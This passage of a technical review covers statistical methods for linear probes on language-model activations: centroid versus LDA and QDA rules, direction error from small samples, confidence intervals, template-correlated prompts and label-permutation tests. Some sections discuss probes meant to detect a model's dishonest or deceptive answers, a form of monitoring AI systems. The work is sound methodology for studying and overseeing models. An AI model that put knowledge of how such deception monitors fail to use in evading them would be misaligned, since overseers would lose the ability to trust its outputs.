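The fourth assumption matters for any probe meant to catch rare events. Suppose the centroids are two standard deviations apart and only 10% of examples are positive. The midpoint threshold classifies 84% correctly, which is worse than the 90% from calling everything negative. Adding the term log(π₁/π₀) moves the boundary slightly beyond the positive centroid and raises accuracy to 93%. The AUROC is 0.92 with either threshold.

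### Two cases in which centroids fail

In the first case, the centroids differ by Δμ = (1, 1), and the two coordinates vary independently within each class, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. The classes are then a third of a standard deviation apart in the first coordinate and two standard deviations apart in the second.

For any weight vector w, a random positive example outscores a random negative one by w·Δμ on average, and the variance of this difference is 2w·Σw. For Gaussian classes this gives

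AUROC = Φ(w·Δμ / √(2w·Σw)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With w = Δμ, the numerator is 2 and w·Σw is 9 + 0.25 = 9.25, so the AUROC is Φ(0.465) ≈ 0.68. The covariance-adjusted weights are (1/9, 4). Both w·Δμ and w·Σw then equal 4.11, and the AUROC is Φ(1.43) ≈ 0.92. Accuracy at the midpoint rises from 63% to 84%.

The adjusted rule does better because it gives almost no weight to the noisy first coordinate. More data would not help the centroid rule, since this calculation already uses the exact centroids.

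In the second case, the centroids coincide. Along some axis, half of the positive examples cluster at −2 and half at +2, while all the negative examples cluster at 0. Both averages are 0, so Δμ is zero and the centroid rule has no direction to use. In a finite sample, Δμ is a small random vector and the rule performs at chance. Yet anyone looking at a plot could separate the classes by checking whether an activation is more than 1 away from 0.

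Logistic regression doesn't solve this problem. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that if the class means are equal, the best linear predictor under any convex loss, including logistic loss, is a constant. Accuracy can hide this failure. A threshold at +1 classifies all the negative examples and half of the positive ones correctly, so accuracy is 75% even though the AUROC along the axis is 0.5.

Two more flexible rules do work here. Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) gives each class its own covariance. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.3, QDA fits a much wider distribution to the positive class and classifies about 98% of examples correctly. The other rule uses several prototypes, which are averages of subgroups within a class. A clustering algorithm such as k-means finds the subgroups, and the rule assigns each new activation to the class of the nearest prototype. With two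 prototypes for the positive class, accuracy is about 99.9%.

Something close to this cancellation occurs in real models. Marks and Tegmark studied simple true and false statements, including comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to the direction for "smaller than" statements. If the two sets were pooled, their contributions to Δμ would largely cancel along that axis. In the 70-billion-parameter version, both sets separated along a common direction.

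Cancellation is sometimes useful. Marks and Tegmark suggest that some directions encode a feature that merely correlates with truth, such as a close association between two words. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so association correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Pooling statements with their negations removes association from Δμ and leaves whatever correlates with truth in both, just as crossing a concept with a confound does. Probes trained on such pooled data generalised better on average.

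### The case for averages

Marks and Tegmark argue that the direction that best separates the classes can differ from the direction that encodes the concept, even if the data contain no confound. Δμ may therefore be a better estimate of the concept's direction even if Σ⁻¹Δμ is the better classifier.

In their scenario, truth lies along one direction and a second feature lies along another that is not perpendicular to it. The second feature varies independently of truth across statements. Because the directions overlap, this variation also shifts activations along the truth direction, which interferes with classification. Logistic regression tilts its weights to reduce the interference. If the classes are perfectly separable, it converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which in this scenario is not perpendicular to the truth direction. The difference between the centroids isn't tilted,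 because the second feature has the same average among true and false statements and cancels in the subtraction.

The first numerical example fits this scenario. Suppose the concept shifts activations by (1, 1) and an unrelated feature moves them along (1, 0), which accounts for the large spread in the first coordinate. Then Δμ is exactly the concept's direction, although its AUROC is only 0.68. The adjusted direction has an AUROC of 0.92 but is 43 degrees away from the concept's direction.

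It is better to report Σ⁻¹Δμ for predicting labels on new data from the same distribution, but Δμ is the natural choice for estimating how the activation changes with the concept. Multiplying the weights of an LDA probe by Σ recovers Δμ.

The adjusted direction can also do worse than Δμ on new data. If the two standard deviations in the example are swapped in another domain, its AUROC drops from 0.92 to 0.60, while that of Δμ stays at 0.68. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the adjusted weights only for test data from the training distribution and plain Δμ for other datasets. Their mean-difference probes generalised about as well as logistic regression on the 13B and 70B models, but worse on the 7B model. Shifting activations along Δμ also usually changed the model's answers more than shifting them along the logistic regression direction.

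The argument assumes that the second feature is independent of the label. If a feature is more common in one class, Δμ includes it, as it included 0.8b in the earlier calculation with a confound. Subtracting the class averages cancels features that vary equally in both classes, but not confounds. The argument also assumes that the concept shifts every activation by the same vector. If it doesn't, Δμ is an average of different shifts.

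### Evidence that two centroids can be enough

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive support for using class averages, or centroids. It studied whether activations reveal if an answer is correct, using 11 language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The main dataset was TruthfulQA, which contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers supplied correct and incorrect answers to each question and recorded the activation at the last token. In each split, they kept all answers to the same question together in either the training set or the test set.

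Before comparing classifiers, Cho and colleagues used partial least squares (PLS) to reduce the activations to a few directions along which they covary most with the label. Probes worked best with two to eight directions. On the nine models for which they compared classifiers in eight dimensions, the centroid rule was always within about 0.02 AUROC of logistic regression. They conclude that correct and incorrect answers differ by a shift of the mean, and that two centroids are enough to detect it.

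The comparison is narrower than that conclusion suggests, because the logistic regression used only the same eight dimensions as the centroids. The paper's probes on the full activations scored 0.02 to 0.08 higher than the centroid rule on the same nine models. Cho and colleagues also write that every geometric classifier they tried was within 0.02 of the linear probe, but the one that measures distance to the outer hull of each class scored 0.02 to 0.05 lower on every model. That makes the hull a poor classifier but doesn't count against centroids.

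The subspace also improves classification. Without it, the mean difference reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91, and PLS added 0.057 on average. For a two-class label, the first PLS direction is Δμ itself, apart from any rescaling of the coordinates. On Qwen2-7B, a probe using only that direction scored 0.828 and one using the first five scored 0.896, so the other four directions help separate the classes.

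This doesn't show that correctness takes up five directions, although Cho and colleagues describe the signal as 2–8 dimensional. Logistic regression on five coordinates still learns a single weight vector in the full space. The extra coordinates may only let that vector tilt away from Δμ, as Σ⁻¹ does in LDA.

On Qwen2-7B, the researchers also compared rules that relax the assumptions one at a time:

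| Rule in the eight-dimensional subspace | AUROC (± spread across five folds) |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.910 ± 0.039 |
| Nearest centroid | 0.913 ± 0.043 |
| Shared covariance (LDA) | 0.913 ± 0.038 |
| Covariance for each class (QDA) | 0.921 ± 0.037 |
| Two prototypes per class | 0.886 ± 0.044 |
| Three prototypes per class | 0.897 ± 0.045 |

Cho and colleagues infer that each class forms a single cluster, because extra prototypes lowered the score. They attribute the small gain from QDA to a slight difference in shape between the two classes. All the differences are smaller than the spread across folds, and the comparison covers only one model. Extra prototypes can also lower the score because k-means splits a class wherever it is widest, which may be unrelated to the label.

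PLS also limits this test. It selects directions by their covariance with the label, which is zero in the example with clusters at −2, 0 and +2, so it would discard the axis that separates the classes before any of the six rules could use it. The table therefore supports a single cluster per class within the subspace PLS chose, but the classes could still differ outside it in ways that leave their means equal.

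Centroids also need few labels, according to the study. With 400 labelled examples from Qwen2-7B, the centroid rule scored 0.907 and logistic regression 0.894. With 10 examples, both scored 0.64. According to the abstract, 25 examples recover 90% of the full-data AUROC on GPT-2, which is the ratio of 0.69 to about 0.77. Because chance is 0.5, 25 examples recover only about 70% of the improvement over chance.

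Success on TruthfulQA did not carry over to other questions. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on three other datasets, using eight of the models. The average AUROC per model was between 0.39 and 0.66. Probes trained on each of these datasets did much better, so the activations did contain a signal. On a fourth dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.98 or more.

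Training on several datasets together raised the average on held-out datasets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. The three GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. The models under a billion parameters were also the only ones without instruction tuning, so the results don't show whether size or instruction tuning matters.

The phrase "one direction" combines the claim that a single shift of the mean describes the difference between correct and incorrect answers within a dataset with the claim that this shift is the same across datasets. These results separate the two. A single shift may describe one dataset quite well, but it can point in a different direction in another, and a good centroid score on the first dataset cannot be used to detect this.

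### Classes that overlap along the mean difference

For many behaviours, Δμ separates the classes poorly even on the data used to compute it. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examined 36 datasets about behaviours of AI assistants, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Every question has one answer that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't. The researchers appended each answer in turn to the question, recorded the layer-13 activation of Llama-2-7B-Chat at the answer token, and computed Δμ as a steering vector.

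They then projected the activations onto the line through the two centroids. For behaviours that were easy to steer, the classes formed two distinct groups along this line. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the classes overlapped heavily. To measure the overlap they used the discriminability index d′, the distance between the two projected means divided by the typical standard deviation within a class:

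d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋)).

In the first numerical example, d′ is 0.66 along Δμ and 2.03 along the adjusted direction.

Braun (2025) projects the same kind of data onto the LDA and logistic-regression directions in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that gives a fuller account of the project. Along these directions, the two classes showed little or no overlap, even for a dataset that was hard to steer. This looks like a real instance of the first numerical example, where the classes are linearly separable but not along Δμ.

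The evidence for the second half of that description is weak. Braun fitted the LDA and logistic-regression directions to 500 positive and 500 negative activations and then plotted the same 1,000 points. With 4,096 dimensions, these directions could have separated the points just as cleanly even if the labels were random. Only held-out activations could show whether the separation is real.

The overlap along Δμ is more reliable, even though it is also measured on training data. Computing the centroids from the same points that are plotted makes the classes look further apart than they are, so held-out activations would probably overlap even more.

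The overlap is compatible with Cho and colleagues' results. They too found that the raw mean difference separated the classes only moderately well on some models, with an AUROC as low as 0.72. If the classes were Gaussian along that direction, that AUROC would correspond to a d′ of about 0.8.

In Braun's thesis, Δμ is the average, across questions, of the activation for the matching answer minus the activation for the non-matching one. In the datasets that were hardest to steer, the individual differences were on average more than four times as long as Δμ, compared with about twice as long in the easiest ones. The individual differences must therefore point in varied directions and partly cancel when averaged.

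The answer token could cause some of this cancellation. If the matching answer is "A" for half of the questions and "B" for the other half, each class contains two clusters, one for each letter, and the individual differences run from B to A in half of the questions and from A to B in the rest. Braun doubts that multiple clusters are responsible, because the lengths of the differences have a single peak. But a vector from A to B is exactly as long as one from B to A, so a single peak doesn't rule out these clusters. A better test would be to compute Δμ separately for questions whose matching answer is "A" and questions whose matching answer is "B". If the letter dominates, the two vectors will point in nearly opposite directions.

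The prompt used to elicit a behaviour also affects the direction. Braun and colleagues computed Δμ for the same behaviours with seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or a ready-made answer. The cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of the variation comes from token position, since the activation after an appended answer serves a different purpose from the one just before an answer. Still, an author who writes "the direction" for a behaviour should specify which type of prompt produced it.

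### Which comparisons to run

The most useful check is to fit nearest centroid, LDA, QDA and a rule with several prototypes per class to the same training data, then compare them on the same held-out data. The last three each relax an assumption of the nearest-centroid rule, so if one of them clearly outperforms it, that indicates which assumption has failed.

A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The invented study has only 96 training activations, so the estimated Σ has no inverse and LDA cannot be applied directly. A common solution is to add a constant λ to each diagonal entry before inverting the matrix. As λ grows, the adjusted direction turns back towards Δμ. With a large λ, LDA and the centroid rule will agree regardless of the data, so the paper should report λ and how the researchers chose it.

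The other solution is to reduce the number of dimensions first, though the result may depend on the method. PLS can discard an axis on which the class means coincide. Principal components follow the directions of greatest variance, so they can discard a low-variance axis that carries most of the useful information, like the second coordinate in the first example. If the four rules rank the same way after both reductions, the ranking is less likely to be an artifact of the reduction method.

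Plots can reveal problems that don't appear in a table of scores. A histogram of held-out activations along Δμ shows whether the classes overlap, whether one is wider and whether either has two peaks. Braun and colleagues scaled this line so that the centroids were at −1 and +1, which makes plots for different behaviours comparable. A second axis can be the part of Σ⁻¹Δμ that is perpendicular to Δμ. On these two axes, the first numerical example appears as two long, slanted clouds that lie side by side but overlap when projected onto Δμ. Neither axis would show a difference between classes with equal means, so the researcher should also plot the first few principal components.

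The paper should also report how much of the within-class variance lies along Δμ, because the direction of the variance affects how well centroids separate the classes. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) classified images into 1,000 categories using centroids of the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, with 85.5% accuracy. They then randomly rotated each category's activations around its centroid, which changed the directions in which the activations spread but kept the centroids and the amount of spread the same. Accuracy rose to 100%. Before the rotation, much of the spread had lain along the directions of the category's own centroid and those of similar categories, where it causes the most errors.

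Avidan and colleagues measure the share of a class's variance that lies along a centroid direction. The equivalent for a two-class probe is

(Δμ·ΣΔμ) / (|Δμ|² × the sum of the variances of all coordinates).

If the spread were equal in all directions, the share would be one divided by the number of dimensions, or about 0.02% for 4,096. A much larger share means the activations vary unusually widely along the direction the probe uses. Their experiments involve many categories rather than a single concept, so they don't show how often probes for concepts like deception have this problem.

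A normal share of variance along Δμ doesn't prove that Δμ is the best direction. In the first numerical example, half of the variance lies along Δμ, as it would if the data were spread evenly in two dimensions. The centroid rule still does badly because the position along Δμ has a correlation of 0.95 with the position perpendicular to it. LDA uses that correlation, so the gap between LDA and the centroid rule can reveal a problem that the share misses.

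### What the results do to the claim of one direction

The comparison of rules can change the claim as follows:

| Held-out result | Likely reason | Effect on the claim of one direction |
|---|---|---|
| All four rules score about the same | The classes differ mainly by a shift of the mean | The claim is compatible with the data, and Δμ is a reasonable estimate |
| LDA clearly beats the centroid rule | The spread tilts the best boundary | One direction may be enough, but the paper must say whether it means Δμ or Σ⁻¹Δμ |
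| QDA clearly beats LDA | The classes differ in shape as well as position | A direction describes only part of the difference |
| Several prototypes clearly beat one | A class contains distinct subgroups | The claim needs testing within each subgroup |
| Only QDA or several prototypes beat chance | The class means coincide | The label is decodable, but the data give no support for a single direction |

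The result in the first row is necessary but not sufficient for a strong claim. In the earlier example where false statements and misleading omissions had perpendicular directions, all four rules can classify every prompt correctly if the clusters are tight. To detect the second direction, a researcher has to compute Δμ separately for each kind of deception and measure the cosine between the two, which is 0 in this example. She should also train a probe on one kind and test it on the other, because the cosine between two weight vectors doesn't determine how well either classifies. For example, the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were nearly perpendicular (absolute cosine 0.08), yet the probes' scores on HaluEval were mostly far below chance.

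This comparison needs a separate set of honest prompts for each kind of deception. If the researcher subtracts the same honest centroid from both deceptive centroids, any peculiarity of those honest prompts enters both difference vectors and makes them look more alike than they are.

The invented study would almost certainly violate the assumption of one cluster per class, because its 120 prompts come from only 12 templates. Prompts from the same template share most of their words, so their activations will probably cluster together. A prototype rule could then do well by memorising templates, and the researchers would have to hold out whole templates to find out whether the rule's subgroups correspond to kinds of deception. Each kind's centroid would then be based on only a few templates, so a low cosine between two directions could be due to sampling noise.

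## Working out what a small sample can show

With only a few templates for each kind of deception, sampling noise alone could make two directions look different. This noise often affects the probe's score much less. The invented study's 96 training activations could produce a fairly accurate classifier but a very inaccurate direction, so the score and the direction need separate error estimates.

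### Why training accuracy carries no information

Suppose a researcher has n training activations with d dimensions and gives each one a target yᵢ of +1 or −1, by coin toss if she likes. A linear probe reproduces these labels if it has weights w and an offset b such that

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every i.

Fitting a linear probe exactly to n activations in d dimensions means solving n linear equations with d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the activations are in general position, the equations have a solution for every choice of targets. General position rules out coincidences such as three points on one line in a plane, or two identical activations with different labels. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can therefore fit any labelling of up to 4,097 activations in general position, and the invented study has only 96 activations.

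Thomas Cover published an exact count for samples of any size in 1965, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Out of the 2ⁿ possible labellings of n points in general position, a linear probe with an offset can reproduce

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)],

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1. Four points in a plane have 16 labellings, for example, and a straight line can reproduce 14 of them. The share that a probe can fit falls to one half only at n = 2(d + 1), which is 8,194 activations in 4,096 dimensions.

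The nearest-centroid rule has no weights to tune, but its training accuracy is just as uninformative, because each training activation is included in the average that defines its own class's centroid. Suppose the labels are random and the activations are pure noise with variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. With 48 examples per class, a training activation's squared distance to the other class's centroid exceeds its squared distance to its own by 2 × 4,096/48 ≈ 171 on average, with a standard deviation of about 26. The rule therefore classifies practically all of its training activations correctly, although its accuracy on new ones is at chance.

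Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the data requirements of probing* that probes usually reach near-perfect training accuracy.

### The interval around the score

The invented probe classified 22 of 24 held-out prompts correctly. The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, runs from 81% to 103%. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values. It contains every true accuracy p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share p̂, where p itself determines the standard error:

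|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the limits

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

If a probe classifies 22 of 24 examples correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 74% to 98%. The probe is better than chance, but the sample is too small to show whether it is mediocre or excellent.

A perfect score needs a confidence interval too. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), Said, Oguntade and colleagues trained probes to tell pleased messages from annoyed ones, and one probe classified all 120 test messages correctly. They computed intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results. Because those results contained no errors, the interval ran from 100% to 100%, and they warn against taking this as proof of perfect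 accuracy. A Wilson interval for 120 out of 120 starts at 97%. If the probe always got either all or none of a topic's messages right, the 15 test topics would give only 15 independent results, and the Wilson interval would start at 80%.

Small test sets are even less informative about the difference between two classifiers. Zhu and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose a text-only classifier scores 19 on the prompts where the invented probe scored 22. At best for the probe, they disagree on three prompts and the probe is right on all three. Two equally good classifiers that disagreed on three prompts would split them 3–0, in either direction, in 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of cases. Even if the probe were right on every disagreement, it would need at least six of them to reach the usual 5% level, so the text-only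 classifier could score no more than 16.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to calculate in advance how many training examples such a comparison needs, using a worst-case bound on the gap between the fitted probe and the best possible one. In their example, keeping the gap below 0.05 in 4,096 dimensions takes about 40,000 examples. But the calculation uses 2³² × 4,097 as the number of possible probes, when 4,097 weights with 2³² possible values each give (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷. With the correct count, the bound gives about 73 million examples, which makes it useless for planning. Their more practical proposal is to draw samples repeatedly from pilot results and count how often the test detects the difference, aiming for at least 80%.

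### Prompts from the same template

The Wilson interval assumes independent results. Prompts from one template share most of their wording, so a probe that gets one of them right will probably get the others right as well. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template, and let each result have variance σ². The sum of m such results has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms of ρσ² each. The variance of their average is therefore

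(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information. With 10 prompts per template and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 120 prompts carry as much information as about 22 independent ones.

Suppose the researchers tested the probe on all 120 prompts through cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, and it got 110 right. The Wilson interval for its accuracy would be 85% to 95% with n = 120, but 73% to 98% with the effective sample size of 22. Writing 100 prompts per template would hardly help, since the 1,200 prompts would provide only about as much information as 24 independent ones. Doubling the number of templates to 24, with ten prompts each, would double the information.

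ρ has to be estimated from the data, and with 12 templates the estimate is rough. A researcher can avoid estimating it by reporting the accuracy for each template or by bootstrapping whole templates. Said and colleagues bootstrapped whole topics, drawing 15 at a time, each with all of its results.

Putting prompts from the same template in both the training set and the test set biases the probe's score, which is a worse problem than a confidence interval that is too narrow. If every prompt from a template has the same label, the probe can learn to associate the template with that label. Keeping each template within one cross-validation fold prevents this. Paraphrases, translations and texts that a language model wrote from the same seed example should also share a fold. Every template should be held out in turn, because testing on only two would leave too little data. With a design effect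 of 5.5, their 20 prompts are equivalent to fewer than four independent ones.

Deciding what counts as a group can be hard. Said and colleagues grouped messages by topic, but the three native authors for each language had written separate blocks of topics, so holding out topics did not show whether the probe would work on a new author's messages. Researchers should group by the broadest thing they want the result to generalise over, and choose the layer and the penalty on large weights without looking at the held-out groups.

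### How far the estimated direction is from the true one

The estimated mean difference is the true one plus an error, Δμ + e. The error is the average deviation of n₁ positive activations minus the average deviation of n₀ negative ones. If the activations are independent and both classes have covariance Σ, then e has covariance Σ(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), and its expected squared length is

tr Σ × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀),

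where tr Σ, the trace, is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. When the variance is spread over many dimensions, very little of e lies along Δμ. The two are then nearly perpendicular, and by Pythagoras the squared length of the estimate is about ‖Δμ‖² plus the squared length of e. The cosine between the estimated and true directions is therefore about

√(‖Δμ‖² / (‖Δμ‖² + tr Σ × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀))).

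If Σ = I (every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated), d = 4,096, ‖Δμ‖ = 6 and there are 48 training prompts per class, the error term is 4,096/24 ≈ 171. Since ‖Δμ‖² is 36, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is √(36/207) ≈ 0.42, which puts them about 65 degrees apart.

The midpoint threshold still classifies about 90% of new activations correctly, because the true centroids lie 6 × 0.42 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations apart along the estimated direction. The exact direction would give 99.9%. The error vector is more than twice as long as Δμ, but it spreads over thousands of dimensions, and a new activation's noise is no larger along it than along any other direction. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 would take about 970 prompts per class, roughly 20 times as many as 90% accuracy requires.

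The cosine also affects experiments that change activations. Erasing the estimated direction in this example would leave 83% of the squared distance between the true centroids, so if the model's output did not change, that would be weak evidence about whether the model uses the concept.

Two features of real data move these figures in opposite directions. Prompts from shared templates are not independent, so the error is larger. If the deviations in every coordinate have a correlation of 0.5 within groups of ten prompts, the error term grows by a factor of 5.5 and the cosine falls to 0.19. But real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and with only 100 dimensions the cosine in the same example would be 0.95. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally from two decades of research, in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, that a large number of dimensions is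 rarely the main obstacle when the data have simple structure. The figure of 0.42 is thus an illustration, and a researcher can't use the number of columns in a table of activations to judge how accurate her direction is.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, tested how quickly the error shrinks as random examples are added. They computed directions separating examples of a concept from N randomly chosen ones, repeated this with new random examples, and added up the variances of the directions' coordinates. For N between 10 and 300, this total variance fell roughly as 1/N for image, table, text and image-text models, although the constant depended on the layer and the method. For directions computed as a difference of means, they derive a total variance of tr Σ/N, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the random examples.

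The theory keeps the concept examples fixed, so it covers the 1/n₀ term but not the 1/n₁ term. Adding random examples can stabilize the direction without making it correct. In the illustration, 48 positive examples and unlimited negative ones would still give a cosine of only 0.54.

### Checking the direction with half-samples

A researcher can check how reproducible a direction is without knowing Σ. She splits the templates at random into two halves, computes Δμ in each half and takes the cosine between the two vectors. She repeats this many times and averages the cosines. In the illustration, each half has 24 prompts per class and the error term doubles to 341, so the expected cosine is 36/(36 + 341) ≈ 0.10, and the directions from the two halves would be almost perpendicular.

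The average half-sample cosine r also gives an estimate for the full sample. Under the assumptions of the derivation, the squared cosine between the full-sample direction and the true one is

2r / (1 + r).

Statisticians know this as the Spearman–Brown correction. With the unrounded r of 0.095, it gives back 0.42 after taking the square root.

Said and colleagues ran the half-sample check on four language models in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language they had 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages, with four pairs on each of 25 topics. They used ten topics to choose a layer and split the other 15 into halves of seven and eight. They also trained a logistic regression on each half and compared the weight vectors. The table shows results for Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google. The accuracies come from a probe at the same layer, trained on the ten topics and tested on the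 15.

| Language and activation | Probe accuracy | Half-sample cosine of Δμ | Half-sample cosine of probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, final token | 98.3% | 0.858 | 0.516 |
| English, average over tokens | 94.2% | 0.724 | 0.182 |
| Hausa, final token | 76.7% | 0.708 | 0.298 |
| Yoruba, final token | 62.5% | 0.105 | −0.016 |

The Yoruba result is less striking than the illustration because the classifier was also poor. The second row is a bigger problem for interpreting probe weights. At that layer, a probe was right 94% of the time, yet two weight vectors, each fitted to about 30 pairs, had almost nothing in common. The mean differences were more consistent than the probe weights in all 23 comparisons, but Said and colleagues had chosen the layers where the mean differences agreed most.

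Larger samples don't guarantee stable weights. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten toxicity probes on different subsets of 500 examples, and the average cosine similarity between their weight vectors was 0.25. The paper treats this diversity as useful for training a model against several probes at once, but it also means that none of the ten vectors can be called "the toxicity direction".

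Some directions appear to be well estimated. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted 150 probes across 25 tasks, each five times with a different fifth of the data left out. Between the two least similar of the five versions, the median cosine was 0.99 for the mean difference and 0.82 to 0.84 for the probe weights. This is an easier test to pass than comparing separate halves of the data, because any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their examples. Mean differences computed from pure noise would therefore have a cosine of about 0.75. The 0.99 for the mean difference is far above that, and under the derivation's assumptions it corresponds to about 0.94 between separate halves.

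Bootstrapping can also make a noisy direction look stable, because the resampled data overlap heavily with the original. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compares the directions of six moral concepts, each from a probe with 2,048 weights and 32 training pairs. He recognises that such a probe can be accurate while its direction is noisy, so he resamples the pairs 200 times and counts a direction as stable if the new directions have an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. For a mean difference, pure noise would score about 0.71, and a score of 0.8 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.28 between directions computed from two separate halves of the data. The 0.8 threshold is therefore less demanding than it looks, though probe weights may behave somewhat differently from mean differences.

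Half-sample cosines also help compare lies with misleading omissions. Even if both have the same true direction, two noisy estimates of it will have a cosine below 1. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the cosine between two directions with the half-sample cosine of each, keeping each patient in only one half. Said and colleagues adjust this reference to the full sample size. If both directions have a half-sample cosine of 0.3, identical true directions would give a full-sample cosine of about 0.6/1.3 ≈ 0.46. A measured cosine of 0.45 between lies and omissions would then be no evidence that their true directions differ.

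The adjusted reference assumes independent errors. Said and colleagues found cosines above this reference in all 15 comparisons between native texts and the same texts translated into English and back, presumably because the two versions share topics and wording.

A confound present in both halves of a sample will produce the same direction twice, so a high half-sample cosine does not establish what the direction encodes. When Said and colleagues turned off the length check, their procedure selected a layer of AfroLlama, a model for African languages, where the Yoruba directions had a half-sample cosine of 0.943. The supposed sentiment direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with the direction that separates long messages from short ones.

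### Shuffling the labels

A label-permutation test measures how often a probe would score this well if the labels had nothing to do with the activations. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole analysis, including training, and records the held-out score. She does this B times and counts the exceedances, meaning the shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. The p-value is

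(1 + exceedances) / (B + 1).

The 1 appears in both places because the real labelling is one of the possible arrangements, and it keeps the p-value from being zero.

Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, tested probes on 636 sentences, each labelled with one of seven "states of mind" from collapse to unity. She shuffled the labels 200 times and trained and tested the probes on the same 20 splits each time. For all five sets of activations, the probes scored higher with the real labels than with any shuffle, so every p-value was 1/201 ≈ 0.005, the smallest that 200 shuffles can give. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models resolve conflicting instructions, used three shuffles. Accuracy fell to between 49.4% and 49.8%, which is some evidence against errors in the code, but three shuffles cannot give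 a p-value below 0.25.

The shuffling has to keep the labels within each group together. Suppose six templates in the invented study are deceptive and six are honest. If the researchers shuffle the 120 labels individually, each template ends up with a mixture of labels, so recognising the template no longer helps a probe predict the label. The shuffled scores will fall to about 50%, and the real 92% will look impressive. If they shuffle the labels of whole templates instead, a probe trained on examples from every template will score well on the shuffled labels too. The p-value will then be high, which shows that the original score could have come from recognising templates.

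Shuffling groups also shows how little data there really is. There are 924 ways to give six of 12 templates the deceptive label. Swapping the names of the classes doesn't change the accuracy, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/924 ≈ 0.002. With three templates per class, there are only 20 arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson faces this limit when testing whether six moral concepts fall into the two groups of three that a psychological theory predicts. He acknowledges that the test could not have reached significance at the 5% level.

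Even a tiny p-value only rejects the hypothesis that labels and activations are unrelated, and any confound makes that hypothesis false. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a classifier reached 80% accuracy using only facts about each prompt, such as the type of constraint it contained, instead of activations. A probe that had learned only those facts would have passed the permutation test. Zhao notes that sentences at the higher levels may use more contemplative phrasing, and a probe that detects phrasing would also outperform every probe trained on shuffled labels. The test also doesn't account for a search over layers unless researchers repeat the search for each shuffle.

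### Probes trained on one to ten positive examples

The strongest case for using small samples is to detect rare behaviour. If a model almost never deceives its users, a developer may have thousands of honest examples and only a few deceptive ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether so few deceptive examples are enough to train a useful probe.

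The experiments tested probes on two tasks. The first was recognising spam in the Enron email collection from the activations of Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. The second was detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from its activations at layer 50, using MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it says in neutral conditions. The experiments compared several types of probe, including linear ones, and repeated the training with ten random shuffles of the data. Every test set was half positive and half negative.

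Adding many negative examples helped when there were few positive ones. The table shows the average change for the five probes with the highest AUROC when training used 1,750 negative emails or 340 honest answers instead of a balanced set. Recall is the share of positives that a probe detects at a threshold where it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

| Test data | Positive training examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
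|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

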